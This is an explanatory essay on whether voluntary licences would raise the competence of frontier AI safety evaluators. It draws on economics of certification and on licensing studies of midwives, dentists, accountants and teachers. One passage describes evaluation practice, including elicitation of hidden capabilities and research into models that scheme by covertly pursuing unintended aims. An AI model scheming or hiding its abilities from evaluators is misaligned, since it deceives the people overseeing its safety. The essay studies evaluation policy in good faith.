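# Voluntary licences for AI safety evaluators: do credentials raise competence?

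## What is a voluntary licence, and who evaluates frontier AI models?

A voluntary licence is a credential that practitioners may earn but do not need in order to work. Economists usually call it certification. Accountancy is the standard example. *Capitalism and Freedom* (Friedman, 1962) explains that in most American states at the time, anybody could work as an accountant, but only people who had passed a particular test could put CPA (certified public accountant) after their names.

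A frontier-model evaluator is a person or organisation that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous capabilities, unsafe behaviour or weak safeguards. Developers want to know, for example, whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Few outside organisations can do this work, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build such models, and standards for qualifying or accrediting them are still at an early stage. A voluntary licence is one obvious way to fill this gap, since it would distinguish some evaluators without barring others from the work. Whether it would also improve evaluations is a separate question, which is harder to answer when people use the words "licence", "certificate" and "accreditation" loosely.

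### What a person without the credential may still do

Friedman distinguished registration, certification and licensing as three levels of control, and policy bodies still use nearly the same scheme. The easiest way to tell the levels apart is by what someone without the credential may do, rather than by their names.

Under a compulsory licence, a person without the credential may not practise at all, and risks a fine or jail for doing so. OECD's *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024) describes a milder version, in which unlicensed employees may do the work if a fully licensed person supervises them. Under certification, a person without the credential may do all the same work and loses at most the use of a title.

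Registration fits the scale awkwardly. Under Friedman's definition, practitioners must enter their names on an official list, but the authority cannot refuse anyone willing to do so. His example is taxi drivers, who display a number in the cab so that a robbed passenger can identify them. The number is not a measure of how well they drive. The OECD does not count registration as an occupational licence, because the burden is too light to affect anyone's choice of work. Other registers are optional or include some check of competence, so the word "registration" alone doesn't show whether a register is compulsory or whether it tests competence. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) adds that a registry is simply a list of individuals, and licensed physicians appear on one too.

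States can regulate the same occupation at different points on the scale. The Institute for Justice, an advocacy group that campaigns against licensing, gives the example of athletic trainers in *Alternatives to Licensing*. Forty-eight American states and the District of Columbia license them, New York lets anyone do the job but reserves the title for people the state has certified, and California does not regulate the occupation. The table uses athletic trainers, Friedman's taxi drivers and the Institute's tree trimmers as examples.

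| Arrangement | What the holder has done | What someone without it may do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | Nothing | Everything | Athletic trainers in California |
| Private certification | Met a private body's requirements | All the work, without claiming the certificate | Tree trimmers in New Hampshire |
| State certification | Met requirements that the state sets or approves | All the work, without the protected title | Athletic trainers in New York |
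| Compulsory registration | Supplied a name and details | No work until they register, which anyone may do | Taxi drivers |
| Compulsory licence | Met a legal test of competence or training | No work, except under supervision in some places | Athletic trainers in 48 states |

A credential's official name is a poor guide to its place in the table. American states commonly use the title "certified nurse aide", but this certificate is a compulsory licence because, according to the National Governors Association, nursing assistants need it to provide certain services in federally regulated nursing facilities.

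Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation, such as a laboratory, is competent to do specified work. Like certification, it is usually voluntary. An unaccredited laboratory can still test unless a law or a customer requires accreditation.

### What state backing adds

Economists treat "voluntary licence" and "certification" as nearly the same thing because neither removes competitors from the market. In *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, Svorny (1997) uses both terms for a credential that identifies those who meet a standard and leaves everyone else free to practise. According to the National Governors Association, the US Department of Labor instead reserves "certification" for credentials from non-governmental bodies and "licence" for government awards that carry legal authority to work. A state credential that nobody needs in order to work fits neither category, and "voluntary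 licence" is a reasonable name for it.

A protected title is the most visible thing a state can add. An uncertified accountant who puts "CPA" on the office door breaks the law. Without such protection, clients must find out for themselves which of several similar-sounding certificates mean anything. State certification may also entitle health workers to payment from Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, according to the National Governors Association.

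Payment rules can make a voluntary credential compulsory in practice. The OECD says that insurers who reimburse only licensed specialists exercise de facto control over who can practise. Something similar could happen to AI evaluators if the handful of companies that build frontier models, or the regulators who oversee them, accepted reports only from certified people. Hardly anyone could then earn a living as an evaluator without the certificate, even though no law would require it.

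Friedman was unsure that the state had to be involved. Private bodies already certified many goods and services, and he thought the market could generally provide certification. His main argument for state involvement was that a certifier who sells information to one buyer cannot stop that buyer from passing it on, so private certifiers may provide less certification than people would willingly pay for. He also expected any voluntary scheme to become more restrictive, because practitioners would press for registration to become certification and for certification to become licensing. In accountancy, some states were already reserving more and more activities for CPAs. A voluntary scheme for evaluators might therefore become compulsory.

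### Credentials for people and recognition for organisations

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish separate standards for bodies that certify people, for laboratories and for inspection bodies. ISO/IEC 17024 sets requirements for bodies that certify people, such as one that issues a personal certificate to a welder who passes a test on sample joints. ISO/IEC 17025 covers "the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of laboratories" (ISO, 2017), such as one that measures lead in tap water. ISO/IEC 17020 does the same for inspection bodies, such as a company that examines lifts. European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* (2026) describes it alongside the new edition of 17024. A chemist's skill cannot be reliably inferred from whether their laboratory is accredited.

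Personal certification therefore has two layers. The certification body examines the welder, and an accreditation body examines the certification body. Only the certification body is accredited. ISO defines accreditation as an independent statement that such a body is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities, and Gaia-X's *Accreditation* reproduces this definition.

The third edition of ISO/IEC 17024 (ISO, 2026) defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". It defines qualification separately, as education, training or work experience that a person can demonstrate. Ten years in machine learning is a qualification, but it does not show that the person can run a sound evaluation. The standard allows people to be certified only under a certification scheme, a set of rules that specifies the competence criteria and how to check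 them. So somebody has to write down what a competent evaluator can do before anyone can certify evaluators under this standard.

The new edition's requirements about artificial intelligence apply to certification bodies that use AI in their own work, for instance to watch candidates during an examination. They do not create a credential for people who test AI. Accreditation under the previous edition (2012) will be recognised internationally until 27 March 2029, according to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17024 Transition Policy* (2026).

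It is not obvious which of these standards suits evaluators best, because many assignments involve both testing and auditing. ISO (2020) defines testing as determining the characteristics of something according to a procedure, and an audit as gathering information and judging how far stated requirements have been met. An evaluator who measures how often a model completes a hacking task is testing, while one who checks whether a developer kept to its own safety framework is closer to auditing.

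### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an unreleased model would make serious cyber-attacks easier. The evaluator must first decide which threat to study. An amateur and a well-funded criminal group need different kinds of help, so a model could greatly expand what the amateur can do but be useless to the group. The evaluator has to work out which steps of an attack currently stop each of them, and whether the model would get them past those steps.

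A common evaluation task is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum wants reviewers to ask whether such exercises test real offensive ability or only puzzle-solving, and it raises the same concern about biology tests that may measure general microbiology. A test can also be too easy to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, or so hard that a model that fails it can still do damage by simpler means.

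The evaluator must also draw out the model's full ability, a process known as elicitation. A model may fail a task because it cannot do it, or because the prompt was clumsy, software tools were missing or its safety training led it to refuse. Evaluators try different prompts, supply tools and sometimes ask the developer for a version with limited safety training. Mistakes in elicitation are hard to see afterwards, because a capable model whose abilities the evaluator failed to draw out looks the same in the final figures as a model that poses no danger.

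Before running these tests, the evaluator has to build an isolated environment and limit what can leave it, because a model with tools, a network connection and instructions to break into systems can reach real machines. The evaluator also needs to protect the developer's secrets, especially when it receives a version of the model with fewer safeguards than the public will get.

Running the tests can take a lot of engineering. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) mentions preparing datasets and connecting the benchmarking software to the model. The results need careful statistical treatment because a model can answer the same prompt differently when tested again. The Frontier Model Forum reports that repeat testing often reveals errors in the original set-up, surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording, and bias in the scoring.

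Finally, the evaluator reports what the evidence supports. To claim that a model cannot assist an attacker because it failed thirty tasks, the evaluator must also show how well those tasks represent real attacks and how hard they tried to get the model to succeed. The Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in safety reasoning. It also says that few people combine technical knowledge of AI with expertise in a field such as biosecurity. Evaluations therefore often need a team, which complicates any credential for individuals.

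### Who does the work

Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and independent research organisations evaluate frontier AI models. Among the independent organisations, METR, a non-profit, has built its own sets of tasks to measure whether models can do AI research autonomously, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Commercial security firms such as Irregular test models' hacking abilities. The laboratories' own teams do much of the testing, and the Frontier Model Forum presents outside assessment as a complement to that work.

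These evaluators differ in their independence and access to models, which no certificate of skill would show. Stein and colleagues compare four idealised types of auditor. Internal teams have ready access to the model but share their employer's interests. Auditors chosen and paid by the developer can be flexible but have a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again. Auditors appointed by a public authority are less exposed to that pressure. Public bodies can have legal powers of access but adjust their resources slowly. Based on case studies of nine other industries, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. The case studies did not measure whether audits in those industries worked, so this advice rests on an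 assumption about which arrangements suit which risks.

"Third party" also has different meanings. The Frontier Model Forum includes outside experts who design tests for a developer's internal use. Under ISO's vocabulary, an external body that acts on the developer's behalf and under its control is carrying out a first-party activity, just as an internal team would be.

### Better holders, better training, better work

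Three claims about a credential are easy to confuse. The first is that holders perform better than non-holders. The second is that earning the credential made them better. The third is that clients now receive better work than they would have without the scheme.

In a hypothetical trial, organisers plant ten flaws in a model. Evaluators who hold a certificate find eight, and those without one find five. The certificate holders do better on this trial, but the whole gap could be a selection effect, meaning that stronger evaluators sought the certificate or were the only ones to pass. Showing a training effect, an improvement that comes from preparing for, earning or keeping the certificate, would require knowing how the same people would have performed without it.

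Clients might gain from the certificate even if evaluators learned nothing in earning it. If developers could not previously tell strong evaluators from weak ones, the certificate could help them choose the strong ones, which is a sorting effect. If developers already knew whom to hire, the certificate would not help them, however large the gap between holders and non-holders. Training can also fail to benefit the client, because an evaluator who has learned a great deal may still produce a poor report after three days with restricted access to the model.

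The client who chooses the evaluator is often the developer, but governments and the public also rely on the result. A developer that wants a reassuring report could use the certificate to find skilled evaluators and then avoid the most thorough ones.

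## How could a voluntary licence raise competence?

A client who cannot tell a strong evaluator from a weak one has no reason to pay the strong one more. The client may therefore hire the weak one, and neither evaluator has much reason to improve. Economists have modelled this problem for decades, and based on their models, a credential could help in several ways.

### When clients cannot see quality

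*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account, and its main example is second-hand cars. Sellers know whether their cars are any good but buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. The owner of a good car would get less than it is worth, and may keep it. The cars still on sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw.

Akerlof gives a numerical example in which this process stops all trade. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer, so both could gain from every sale. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars have a quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so they are worth an average of 0.75 to a buyer, which is less than the price. More generally, at any price p up to 2, the average quality on offer is p/2 and buyers would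 pay at most 0.75p. A price above 2 attracts no better cars, so nobody trades.

Evaluators can improve, unlike the used cars in Akerlof's example. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge sellers by the average of a group, the reward for good quality goes mainly to the group. An evaluator who spends six months learning to draw out a model's full abilities slightly raises the average standard of evaluators, and all of them share the benefit. If she could earn a credential that clients trusted, she could keep more of the reward herself. This is the simplest reason to expect a licence to encourage training. Akerlof similarly argues that schools can certify talent that employers would otherwise be unable to use, but only if employers find the school credible.

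Besides licensing and certification, Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, brand names and chains, which give customers some protection or a way to retaliate. An evaluation organisation can hardly guarantee that a model is safe, but it can build a reputation. A certificate would therefore be most useful to a newcomer without a reputation, or to a government department that has never commissioned an evaluation.

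### When a credential separates able people from the rest

A certificate helps clients only if stronger evaluators obtain it more readily than weaker ones. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out when this happens. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart when hiring. Workers can obtain a credential by completing y* units of study. Each unit costs a less able worker 1 and a more able worker one half, counting time and mental strain as well as money. Employers pay 2 to anyone with the credential and 1 to anyone else.

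A less able worker will not bother with the credential if 2 − y* < 1, which means that y* must be greater than 1. A more able worker will obtain it if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means that y* must be less than 2. The credential therefore separates the two groups when

1 < y* < 2.

More generally, if each unit of study costs the less able a₁ and the more able a₂, the condition is

1/a₁ < y* < 1/a₂.

A licence can separate strong evaluators from weak ones only if studying for it is easier for the strong ones. A requirement that burdens everyone equally, such as a flat fee, cannot separate them.

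The numerator of each fraction, 1, is the extra pay that the credential brings. If the extra pay rises to 2 in Spence's original example, y* has to lie between 2 and 4, so a credential that takes 1.5 units of study no longer keeps anybody out. A certificate for evaluators might therefore keep weak evaluators out while it is a minor distinction but stop doing so once large contracts depend on it, unless the exam becomes harder. An exam that weak evaluators cannot pass however long they study would avoid this problem.

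Nobody in Spence's example becomes more productive by studying, so the whole productivity gap between holders and non-holders is a selection effect. Raising the education requirement, y*, from 1.1 to 1.9 costs each holder another 0.4 without helping employers sort people any better. If the two groups are the same size, everyone would be better off with no credential, because they would all earn 1.5 and nobody would have to study. Spence accepts that the example leaves out the value of putting the right people in the right jobs, which is the main thing a client would want from a certificate for evaluators.

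A credential can also persist without conveying any information. If employers assume that anyone without it is less able, all workers may obtain it to avoid suspicion, and none would gain by giving it up alone. In Spence's example with two groups of equal size, this can happen whenever the required level of education, y*, is below 0.5.

In Spence's model, employers eventually discover how productive their workers are and correct any mistaken beliefs about the credential. Clients of evaluators could go on trusting a poor certificate for a long time, because a dangerous ability that an evaluator missed might not come to light for years. The OECD describes professional services as "credence goods", whose quality the average buyer cannot easily judge even after the purchase.

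### Who stays in the work, and who trains for it

Good evaluators can take their skills elsewhere, just as the owners in Akerlof's model keep their good cars. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Leland applied the argument to professions and asked whether a minimum standard would help. Svorny explains the mechanism using doctors. If patients cannot identify the best doctors, all doctors charge a fee that reflects average quality, and the most talented people choose careers in which they can show their ability. A minimum standard excludes the least skilled, and the resulting rise in fees attracts more able people. Both changes raise average quality, even if no individual doctor improves.

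For evaluators, the better-paid alternative might be a job at an AI developer, where colleagues can see how good they are. A voluntary certificate could keep some skilled evaluators in outside evaluation by letting them charge more, without forcing anyone else out. According to Svorny, Leland preferred certification because buyers could still choose a cheaper, lower-quality service.

Leland found that minimum standards increase welfare in a number of cases, though not necessarily all, and that a profession setting its own standard is likely to set it too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that the lemons problem is general but showed that other results depend on what suppliers could earn elsewhere. If these opportunity costs are decreasing, licensing is not always desirable and the market does not generally supply too little quality. Hidden quality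 therefore does not by itself justify a standard.

Leland's argument concerns how able practitioners are, while Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, was more concerned with how well they choose to work. An able evaluator may run only a few easy prompts if the client will never know the difference, which economists call moral hazard. In Shapiro's model, training makes good work easier, so trained people do it more often. A licence forces everyone to train to a minimum level, while a certificate shows clients how much training each practitioner has had and so rewards those who train more. Svorny notes that the argument requires reputation to have some value in the market, since otherwise even well-trained people would gain nothing by working carefully.

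Shapiro found that both licensing and certification tend to benefit clients who care a lot about quality at the expense of those who care less. Under certification, people may also train far more than the work requires in order to stand out, which can leave everyone worse off than under licensing or no regulation at all. This resembles the wasteful studying Spence described, except that some of the training is useful. Svorny writes that Leland and Shapiro both thought certification would achieve the same results as licensing, but this seems to make Shapiro more favourable to certification than he was.

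### Why certification may be enough

Friedman and many later economists preferred certification to licensing. If clients lack information, a certificate provides it, and banning uncertified practitioners adds no further information. Clients can still hire someone without the certificate, perhaps because that person is cheaper or has an unusual skill that the exam doesn't test. Friedman also doubted that patients rely much on a doctor's licence. They ask friends, relatives and other doctors, and they can look for specialist certificates that the profession awards without the state.

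Svorny gives two traditional exceptions. The first is that a state may think some people choose badly even when they have the information, which is not very plausible for AI developers. The second, harm to third parties, is more relevant. A patient who hires a poor doctor for an infectious disease may infect other people, so society has a reason to limit the patient's choice. Similarly, a certificate leaves a developer free to hire a poor evaluator and release a dangerous model, which may harm the public.

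Svorny adds that licensing may make doctors more careful because they fear losing their licences. Licensed doctors have invested years in training and earn more than they could elsewhere, and they would lose both if the state revoked their licences. Certified people have less to lose, because competition from uncertified people limits how much extra they can earn. An evaluator who got most of her work through a certificate would still have reason to be careful, though. This extra care counts as a training effect because the need to keep the credential causes it, even though the evaluator has learned nothing.

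A different objection applies when skilled people are scarce. *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2019) models a market in which some people knowingly sell a service they lack the skill to provide. Before any regulation, clients pay less because they know they might hire a charlatan. If the state publicly identifies the charlatans, they leave and prices rise to match the better service. Prices then rise further because fewer people are competing for the work, so clients end up worse off overall. Leland and Shapiro avoid this result because higher prices bring in more good practitioners in their models, whereas Berk and van Binsbergen assume that the supply of skilled people does not respond to price.

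Their assumption may suit frontier-model evaluation fairly well for the next few years, because few people have all the necessary skills. But their result is about what clients gain net of the price they pay, and does not imply that the work gets worse. If the main aim is to protect the public from dangerous models, better evaluations could still be worth having even if developers pay more for them. They also find that disclosure increases the combined welfare of clients and practitioners by matching them better.

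### One hundred evaluators

A numerical example makes the three effects easier to separate. Suppose 100 evaluators examine models in which an organiser has planted a flaw. Fifty find the flaw 80% of the time, and the other fifty find it 40% of the time. Clients can't tell the two groups apart and spread the work evenly, so evaluators find the flaw in 60% of jobs on average.

Now a certificate appears, and exactly the better half of the evaluators obtain it. Holders' success rate is 40 percentage points higher than non-holders', which is entirely a selection effect. The average success rate is still 60% across the 100 evaluators, and also across jobs if clients ignore the certificate. If clients instead give holders 90% of the work, the average across jobs rises to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. Out of 1,000 jobs, evaluators now find the flaw in 760 rather than 600. No evaluator has become more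 skilled, so the 16-point gain is entirely a sorting effect.

Suppose instead that the licence has a training effect. All 100 evaluators study for the exam, and the weaker half improve from 40% to 50% but still fail. The average evaluator rises from 60% to 65%, and so does the average job, even if clients ignore the certificate. But the gap between holders and non-holders shrinks from 40 points to 30, so using it to measure the benefit of training would wrongly suggest a decline.

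The two effects should therefore produce different test results. If selection explains the gap, people who later earn the certificate should already be better at finding planted flaws before they start preparing, and their scores should not rise much afterwards. If training matters, they should improve more than similar people who never prepared. The clearest way to check would be to offer a limited number of places on the scheme by lottery and then test all applicants.

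Comparing people who narrowly passed with people who narrowly failed is cheaper but tests only the effect of the certificate itself. The two groups have similar ability, so the comparison can show whether holding the certificate brings people more work or encourages them to take more care. It cannot show what they learned while studying, because both groups studied.

To detect sorting, a researcher has to look at jobs as well as people. Licence holders should win a larger share of the work or charge higher fees, and evaluations should uncover more flaws even if individual evaluators' scores don't change. The improvement should be greatest among clients who previously knew least about evaluators. A rise in the average skill of all evaluators is harder to interpret, since it could come from training or from the better entrants that Leland expected. For a similar reason, Kleiner and Soltas (2022)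 include both worker quality and selection in the model they use to estimate the effects of licensing across American states.

### When the certificate does not help

The example assumed that the exam identified the better half perfectly and that clients used the result and wanted the flaw found. The table uses the same 100 evaluators but changes these assumptions.

| What happens | Success rate of holders | Success rate of non-holders | Success rate of the average job |
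|---|---|---|---|
| Better half certify, clients ignore the certificate | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Better half certify, holders get 90% of the work | 80% | 40% | 76% |
| Exam passes 70% of the better half and 30% of the weaker half, holders get 90% of the work | 68% | 52% | 66% |
| Certifier passes all of the better half and half of the weaker half, holders get 90% of the work | 67% | 40% | 64% |
| Better half certify, clients want leniency and give non-holders 90% of the work | 80% | 40% | 44% |

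Most of the benefit disappears if the exam tracks ability only loosely. In the third row, a strong evaluator is still more than twice as likely to pass as a weak one, but the gain from sorting falls from 16 points to about 6. An exam unrelated to ability would produce no gain. Existing exams give some cause for concern. Friedman quotes a Maryland law that made trainee barbers study bacteriology and the structure of the skin, and Berk and van Binsbergen report anecdotal evidence that even highly skilled doctors and financial advisers cannot pass their professional exams without studying. An exam for evaluators would need evidence of predictive validity, meaning that people who score well on it also do better in the job.

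Clients may be unable to act on the certificate even if it is accurate. For fifty holders to take 90% of the work, each must do 1.8 times as much as before. If each has time for only 20% more, their share rises from 50% to 60% and the average job improves to 64%, assuming the extra work doesn't make them careless. The rest of the improvement would come only once more strong evaluators entered the field. Other clients may ignore the certificate because they already know whom they trust or because any report will satisfy their regulator.

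The certifier's income can also undermine the scheme. A body that charges each successful candidate would earn 50% more by certifying 75 people rather than 50, as in the fourth row of the table. The average job would fall from 76% to 64%, and clients might not notice for some time. Edelman's study of website trust seals found that sites with one particular seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. If existing practitioners control the scheme, they have the opposite incentive, because they gain from keeping newcomers out. Friedman cites a survey by Walter Gellhorn, which found that 75% of American licensing boards consisted only of practitioners of the licensed occupation. Under a voluntary scheme, people who deserved the certificate but were denied it by too high a standard could still work.

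Finally, whoever pays for an evaluation may prefer a lenient evaluator. The OECD notes that a poor audit can satisfy the company that ordered it while harming investors and creditors. The same conflict can arise when AI developers choose their own evaluators, because a developer close to a planned release may not want anyone to find a serious flaw. In the last row of the table, such developers avoid certified evaluators, and the average job they receive falls to 44%, compared with 60% if there were no certificate.

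A developer might find it safer to hire a certified evaluator who is known to go easy on clients. A test of skill would not prevent this, just as a licensing exam cannot screen out a doctor who intends to defraud patients, an example Svorny gives. Some developers do want evaluators to find flaws, because they need to know what to fix before release or expect blame if something goes wrong. The certificate could work for them as it does in the second row, but someone else would have to choose the evaluator for developers who don't want flaws found.

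## Does compulsory licensing improve the quality of work?

Most researchers who have looked for an effect of compulsory licensing on the quality of work have found little or none, even though compulsory licences affect even clients who pay no attention to credentials. The clearest exception is the licensing of American midwives in the early twentieth century, which seems to have saved lives.

### Midwives and maternal deaths

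Around 1900, 95% of American babies were born at home, usually with a single doctor or midwife. Roughly 700 mothers died for every 100,000 live births. Nearly half of these deaths came from puerperal fever, an infection that attendants could carry between patients. Most states already licensed doctors, but only eight licensed midwives.

Another 22 states introduced midwifery licences between 1900 and 1940. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, used the timing of these laws to estimate their effect. Their basic model is

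ln(M_st) = β₀ + β₁L_st + β₂X_st + v_s + w_t + ε_st

where M_st is maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in state s and year t, and L_st is 1 if the state requires midwives to hold a licence and 0 if it does not. The state term v_s absorbs lasting differences between states. The year term w_t absorbs nationwide changes, such as the arrival of sulfa drugs in 1937. X_st covers things that changed within a state, including the number of doctors per head and whether women could vote, and ε_st is the remaining error. The coefficient β₁ therefore compares the change in deaths when a state introduced its licence with the change elsewhere over the same years.

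Maternal deaths fell by an estimated 7–8%, or about 44 per 100,000 births (β₁ ≈ −0.08). Judging by the standard error in the version that gives each state its own time trend, the true fall was probably between 3% and 12%.

Anderson and colleagues checked several other explanations for the fall in maternal deaths. Deaths did not start falling before the laws came in. A general improvement in hygiene should have reduced deaths from tetanus and from sepsis unrelated to childbirth, but neither changed much. As far as the patchy hospital data show, the laws did not coincide with a move to hospital births. Deaths recorded under the causes that doctors sometimes used to disguise a maternal death did not rise either. Separate data from 539 cities and towns show a fall of 6.7% when each has its own time trend, although this estimate is less certain.

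The effect seems a little large given the share of births that midwives attended. They attended about 40% of births before the First World War, so a 7% fall in all maternal deaths would mean a fall of about 18% among their own clients. By 1935 they attended at most 13% of births, so deaths among their clients would have to fall by more than half. This is possible, since a Swedish study estimated that trained midwives reduced some kinds of maternal death by 46%. But part of the fall may have come from other things the states did at about the same time.

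### Why the midwives' licence may have worked

The estimate combines all the licence's effects. It may have pushed out the worst midwives, taught the others, or changed how many women could find and afford a midwife. Differences between states offer some evidence on which of these effects mattered most.

In eight of the 18 states with usable data, a midwife could get a licence after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Deaths fell by about 5% under these laws, and by almost exactly the same amount in states that required an exam. They fell by about 13% in states that required midwives to graduate from a recognised school, but with so few states this difference could be due to chance.

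South Carolina taught midwives basic cleanliness and what not to do, then had them attend four deliveries under a nurse's supervision. The licence most likely worked through this training. If it had worked mainly by excluding people, the number of midwives should have fallen. Census data show no clear fall, though they probably miss many untrained women who occasionally helped a neighbour give birth. Lazuka's study of five rural Swedish parishes, which Anderson and colleagues cite, also supports a training effect. Newborns were much more likely to survive their first month if a trained midwife had delivered them, although the families who called one may have differed in other ways.

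Licensing laws were unusually likely to have a measurable effect on early midwifery. Many midwives had no formal training, so a short course could correct dangerous habits. Each birth had one attendant, whose mistakes could kill the mother within days. Maternal deaths were common enough to measure, and officials recorded them. The laws also introduced the first standard, whereas most later reforms adjusted an existing one.

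A licence did not guarantee good practice. Doctors often used forceps unnecessarily and carried infections from their other patients. According to studies from the period, mothers attended by doctors died more often than those attended by trained midwives, though doctors may have taken on more of the difficult births.

Modern midwifery laws have had different results. Kiser (2024) examined American births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20–30% when states licensed midwives who are not nurses. The study found little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or infants. These licences gave women more options, whereas the early laws required training for midwives who were already working. Childbirth had also become far safer by the time of the modern laws.

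### Raising an existing standard

American states have long licensed dentists, but some make it much harder than others to qualify. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, used this variation to study the teeth of new Air Force personnel. In an earlier version of the study, they classed a state as strict if it failed more than a fifth of candidates and did not readily accept dentists licensed elsewhere. Lenient states passed over 90% of candidates and accepted dentists from other states more readily.

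Recruits from states with strict licensing rules did not have healthier teeth, according to NBER's summary of that earlier version, *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* (1997). But dental prices could be expected to rise by 14–16% in a state that moved from the most lenient rules to the strictest, and dentists in strict states earned 10% more.

Dentists in strict states may still have been better. A recruit's dental health depends on how often he saw a dentist as well as on the quality of the treatment, and higher prices may have kept some families away. If treatment was better but fewer people received it, average dental health could be unchanged. The study is therefore stronger evidence about whether the public benefited than about the skill of individual dentists.

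Accountants provide a more detailed test. Candidates for the CPA licence used to need 120 semester hours of college education, or about four years. Florida raised the requirement to 150 hours in 1983, and every other American jurisdiction eventually did the same. Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, began by examining who took the exam, and found that the number of first-time candidates fell by about 15% after the change. The number who passed all four sections at one sitting fell by 10%, and the number who failed all four fell by 14%, but the difference between these two declines could easily be due to chance.

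Losing candidates who would have passed at the first attempt may have harmed the profession, and it gained nothing from losing those who would have failed anyway. Barrios suggests that the extra year required able candidates to give up a lot because they had good alternatives.

Barrios then compared the careers of more than 23,000 CPAs, using their online résumés. Accountants who had qualified under the new rule were promoted or made partner no faster than the others, and they stayed at their firms for about as long. These measures are indirect, because a good auditor may be slow to win promotion, and Barrios warns that the rule could have had benefits that do not appear in the résumés. However, accountants with master's degrees did rise faster in the same data, so the measures could detect some differences. One reason the rule showed no benefit may be that it let candidates choose courses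 with little connection to accounting.

By 1999, 43 states also required prospective teachers to pass a test, according to NBER's *Teacher Certification Raises Salaries but not Quality* (2003). In *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (2003), Angrist and Guryan estimated that these requirements raised teachers' wages by 3–5% but did not measurably improve their quality. They measured quality by teachers' educational background, according to a later version of the paper, *Does teacher testing raise teacher quality?* (2007). A test could keep out bad teachers with good degrees without changing this measure.

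### Licensed and unlicensed people doing the same job

When a licence is compulsory, researchers normally have no unlicensed workers to compare licence holders with. New York City's schools were an exception because they could not find enough certified teachers. In the 1999–2000 school year, about 60% of the teachers they hired were uncertified. The city also recruited from abroad and through programmes that put graduates into classrooms after a short course, such as Teaching Fellows, which gave them seven weeks of summer training.

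*What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?* (Kane, Rockoff and Staiger, 2008) compared the test scores of these teachers' pupils in grades four to eight. It adjusted for each pupil's previous scores, absences and poverty, and for the make-up of the class and school. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations of pupils' scores, after allowing for how long each teacher had taught. The number hired includes teachers of other grades, whose pupils were not compared.

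| Type of teacher | Number hired, 1999–2005 | Maths scores compared with certified teachers' pupils | Reading scores compared with certified teachers' pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 23,306 | – | – |
| Uncertified | 15,910 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Teaching Fellows | 8,976 | No significant difference | 0.01 lower |
| Teach for America | 1,544 | 0.02 higher | No significant difference |
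| Recruited from abroad | 2,052 | 0.02 lower | No significant difference |

Differences among teachers with the same certification status were much larger. The best quarter of elementary-school maths teachers raised scores by 0.33 standard deviations more than the worst quarter. A head teacher who knew only whether an applicant was certified would therefore have known almost nothing about how well that person taught.

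This is unusually direct evidence against the claim that licence holders perform better, but the city did not assign teachers to classes at random. Uncertified teachers tended to work in schools with poorer pupils and lower pass rates, and the adjustments may not have fully corrected for this. Training could also have improved teaching even though the averages were equal, if the uncertified teachers had more natural ability. The limited data on teachers' colleges do not suggest that they did, since certified teachers came from slightly more selective ones.

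Licensed and unlicensed people may also compete in home services, because rules for the same trade vary from state to state. Farronato and colleagues (2020) studied home-improvement workers, such as painters and interior designers, in online markets. According to the Institute for Justice, they found that licensing had no effect on customers' satisfaction or hiring decisions, which would rule out a sorting effect.

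### Why null results can be weak evidence

Opponents of licensing often tally the results of studies. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020) describes a review by the Mercatus Center, which also argues against licensing. Three of its 19 studies found that licensing helped consumers, four found that it harmed them and the rest were unclear, mixed or neutral. The Institute for Justice lists 29 entries, of which five are positive, three negative, nine mixed and 12 null.

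These totals suggest that large improvements are rare. They are less useful for deciding whether licensing has any effect, because the studies measured such different outcomes. The Institute's list includes studies that judged barbers by their Yelp ratings, pilots by flight delays and accountants by their insurance premiums. Customers can rate a haircut fairly well, but flight delays are weak evidence of a pilot's skill.

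Many of the studies also compare strict licensing with lenient licensing, which can make a real effect very hard to detect. Suppose a state lowers the pass rate in its dental exam from 90% to 80%, so that one in nine of the people who would have qualified now fails. Existing dentists keep their licences, so if 3% of dentists are new each year, only about 30% will have taken the harder exam after ten years. The people it excluded would have made up about 3% of the profession. Even if their patients' teeth would have been 20% worse than other people's, average dental health would improve by less than 1%, which researchers would be unlikely to notice in the teeth of Air Force recruits.

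A law that introduces a first standard can affect far more of the workforce at once than one that changes an existing standard, although some states exempted experienced midwives. Anderson and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast their result with studies that found no effect from stricter or looser rules. In one of these studies, requiring certified nurse-midwives to work under a doctor's supervision had no effect on birth weight or injuries during birth, but these midwives had already met a standard.

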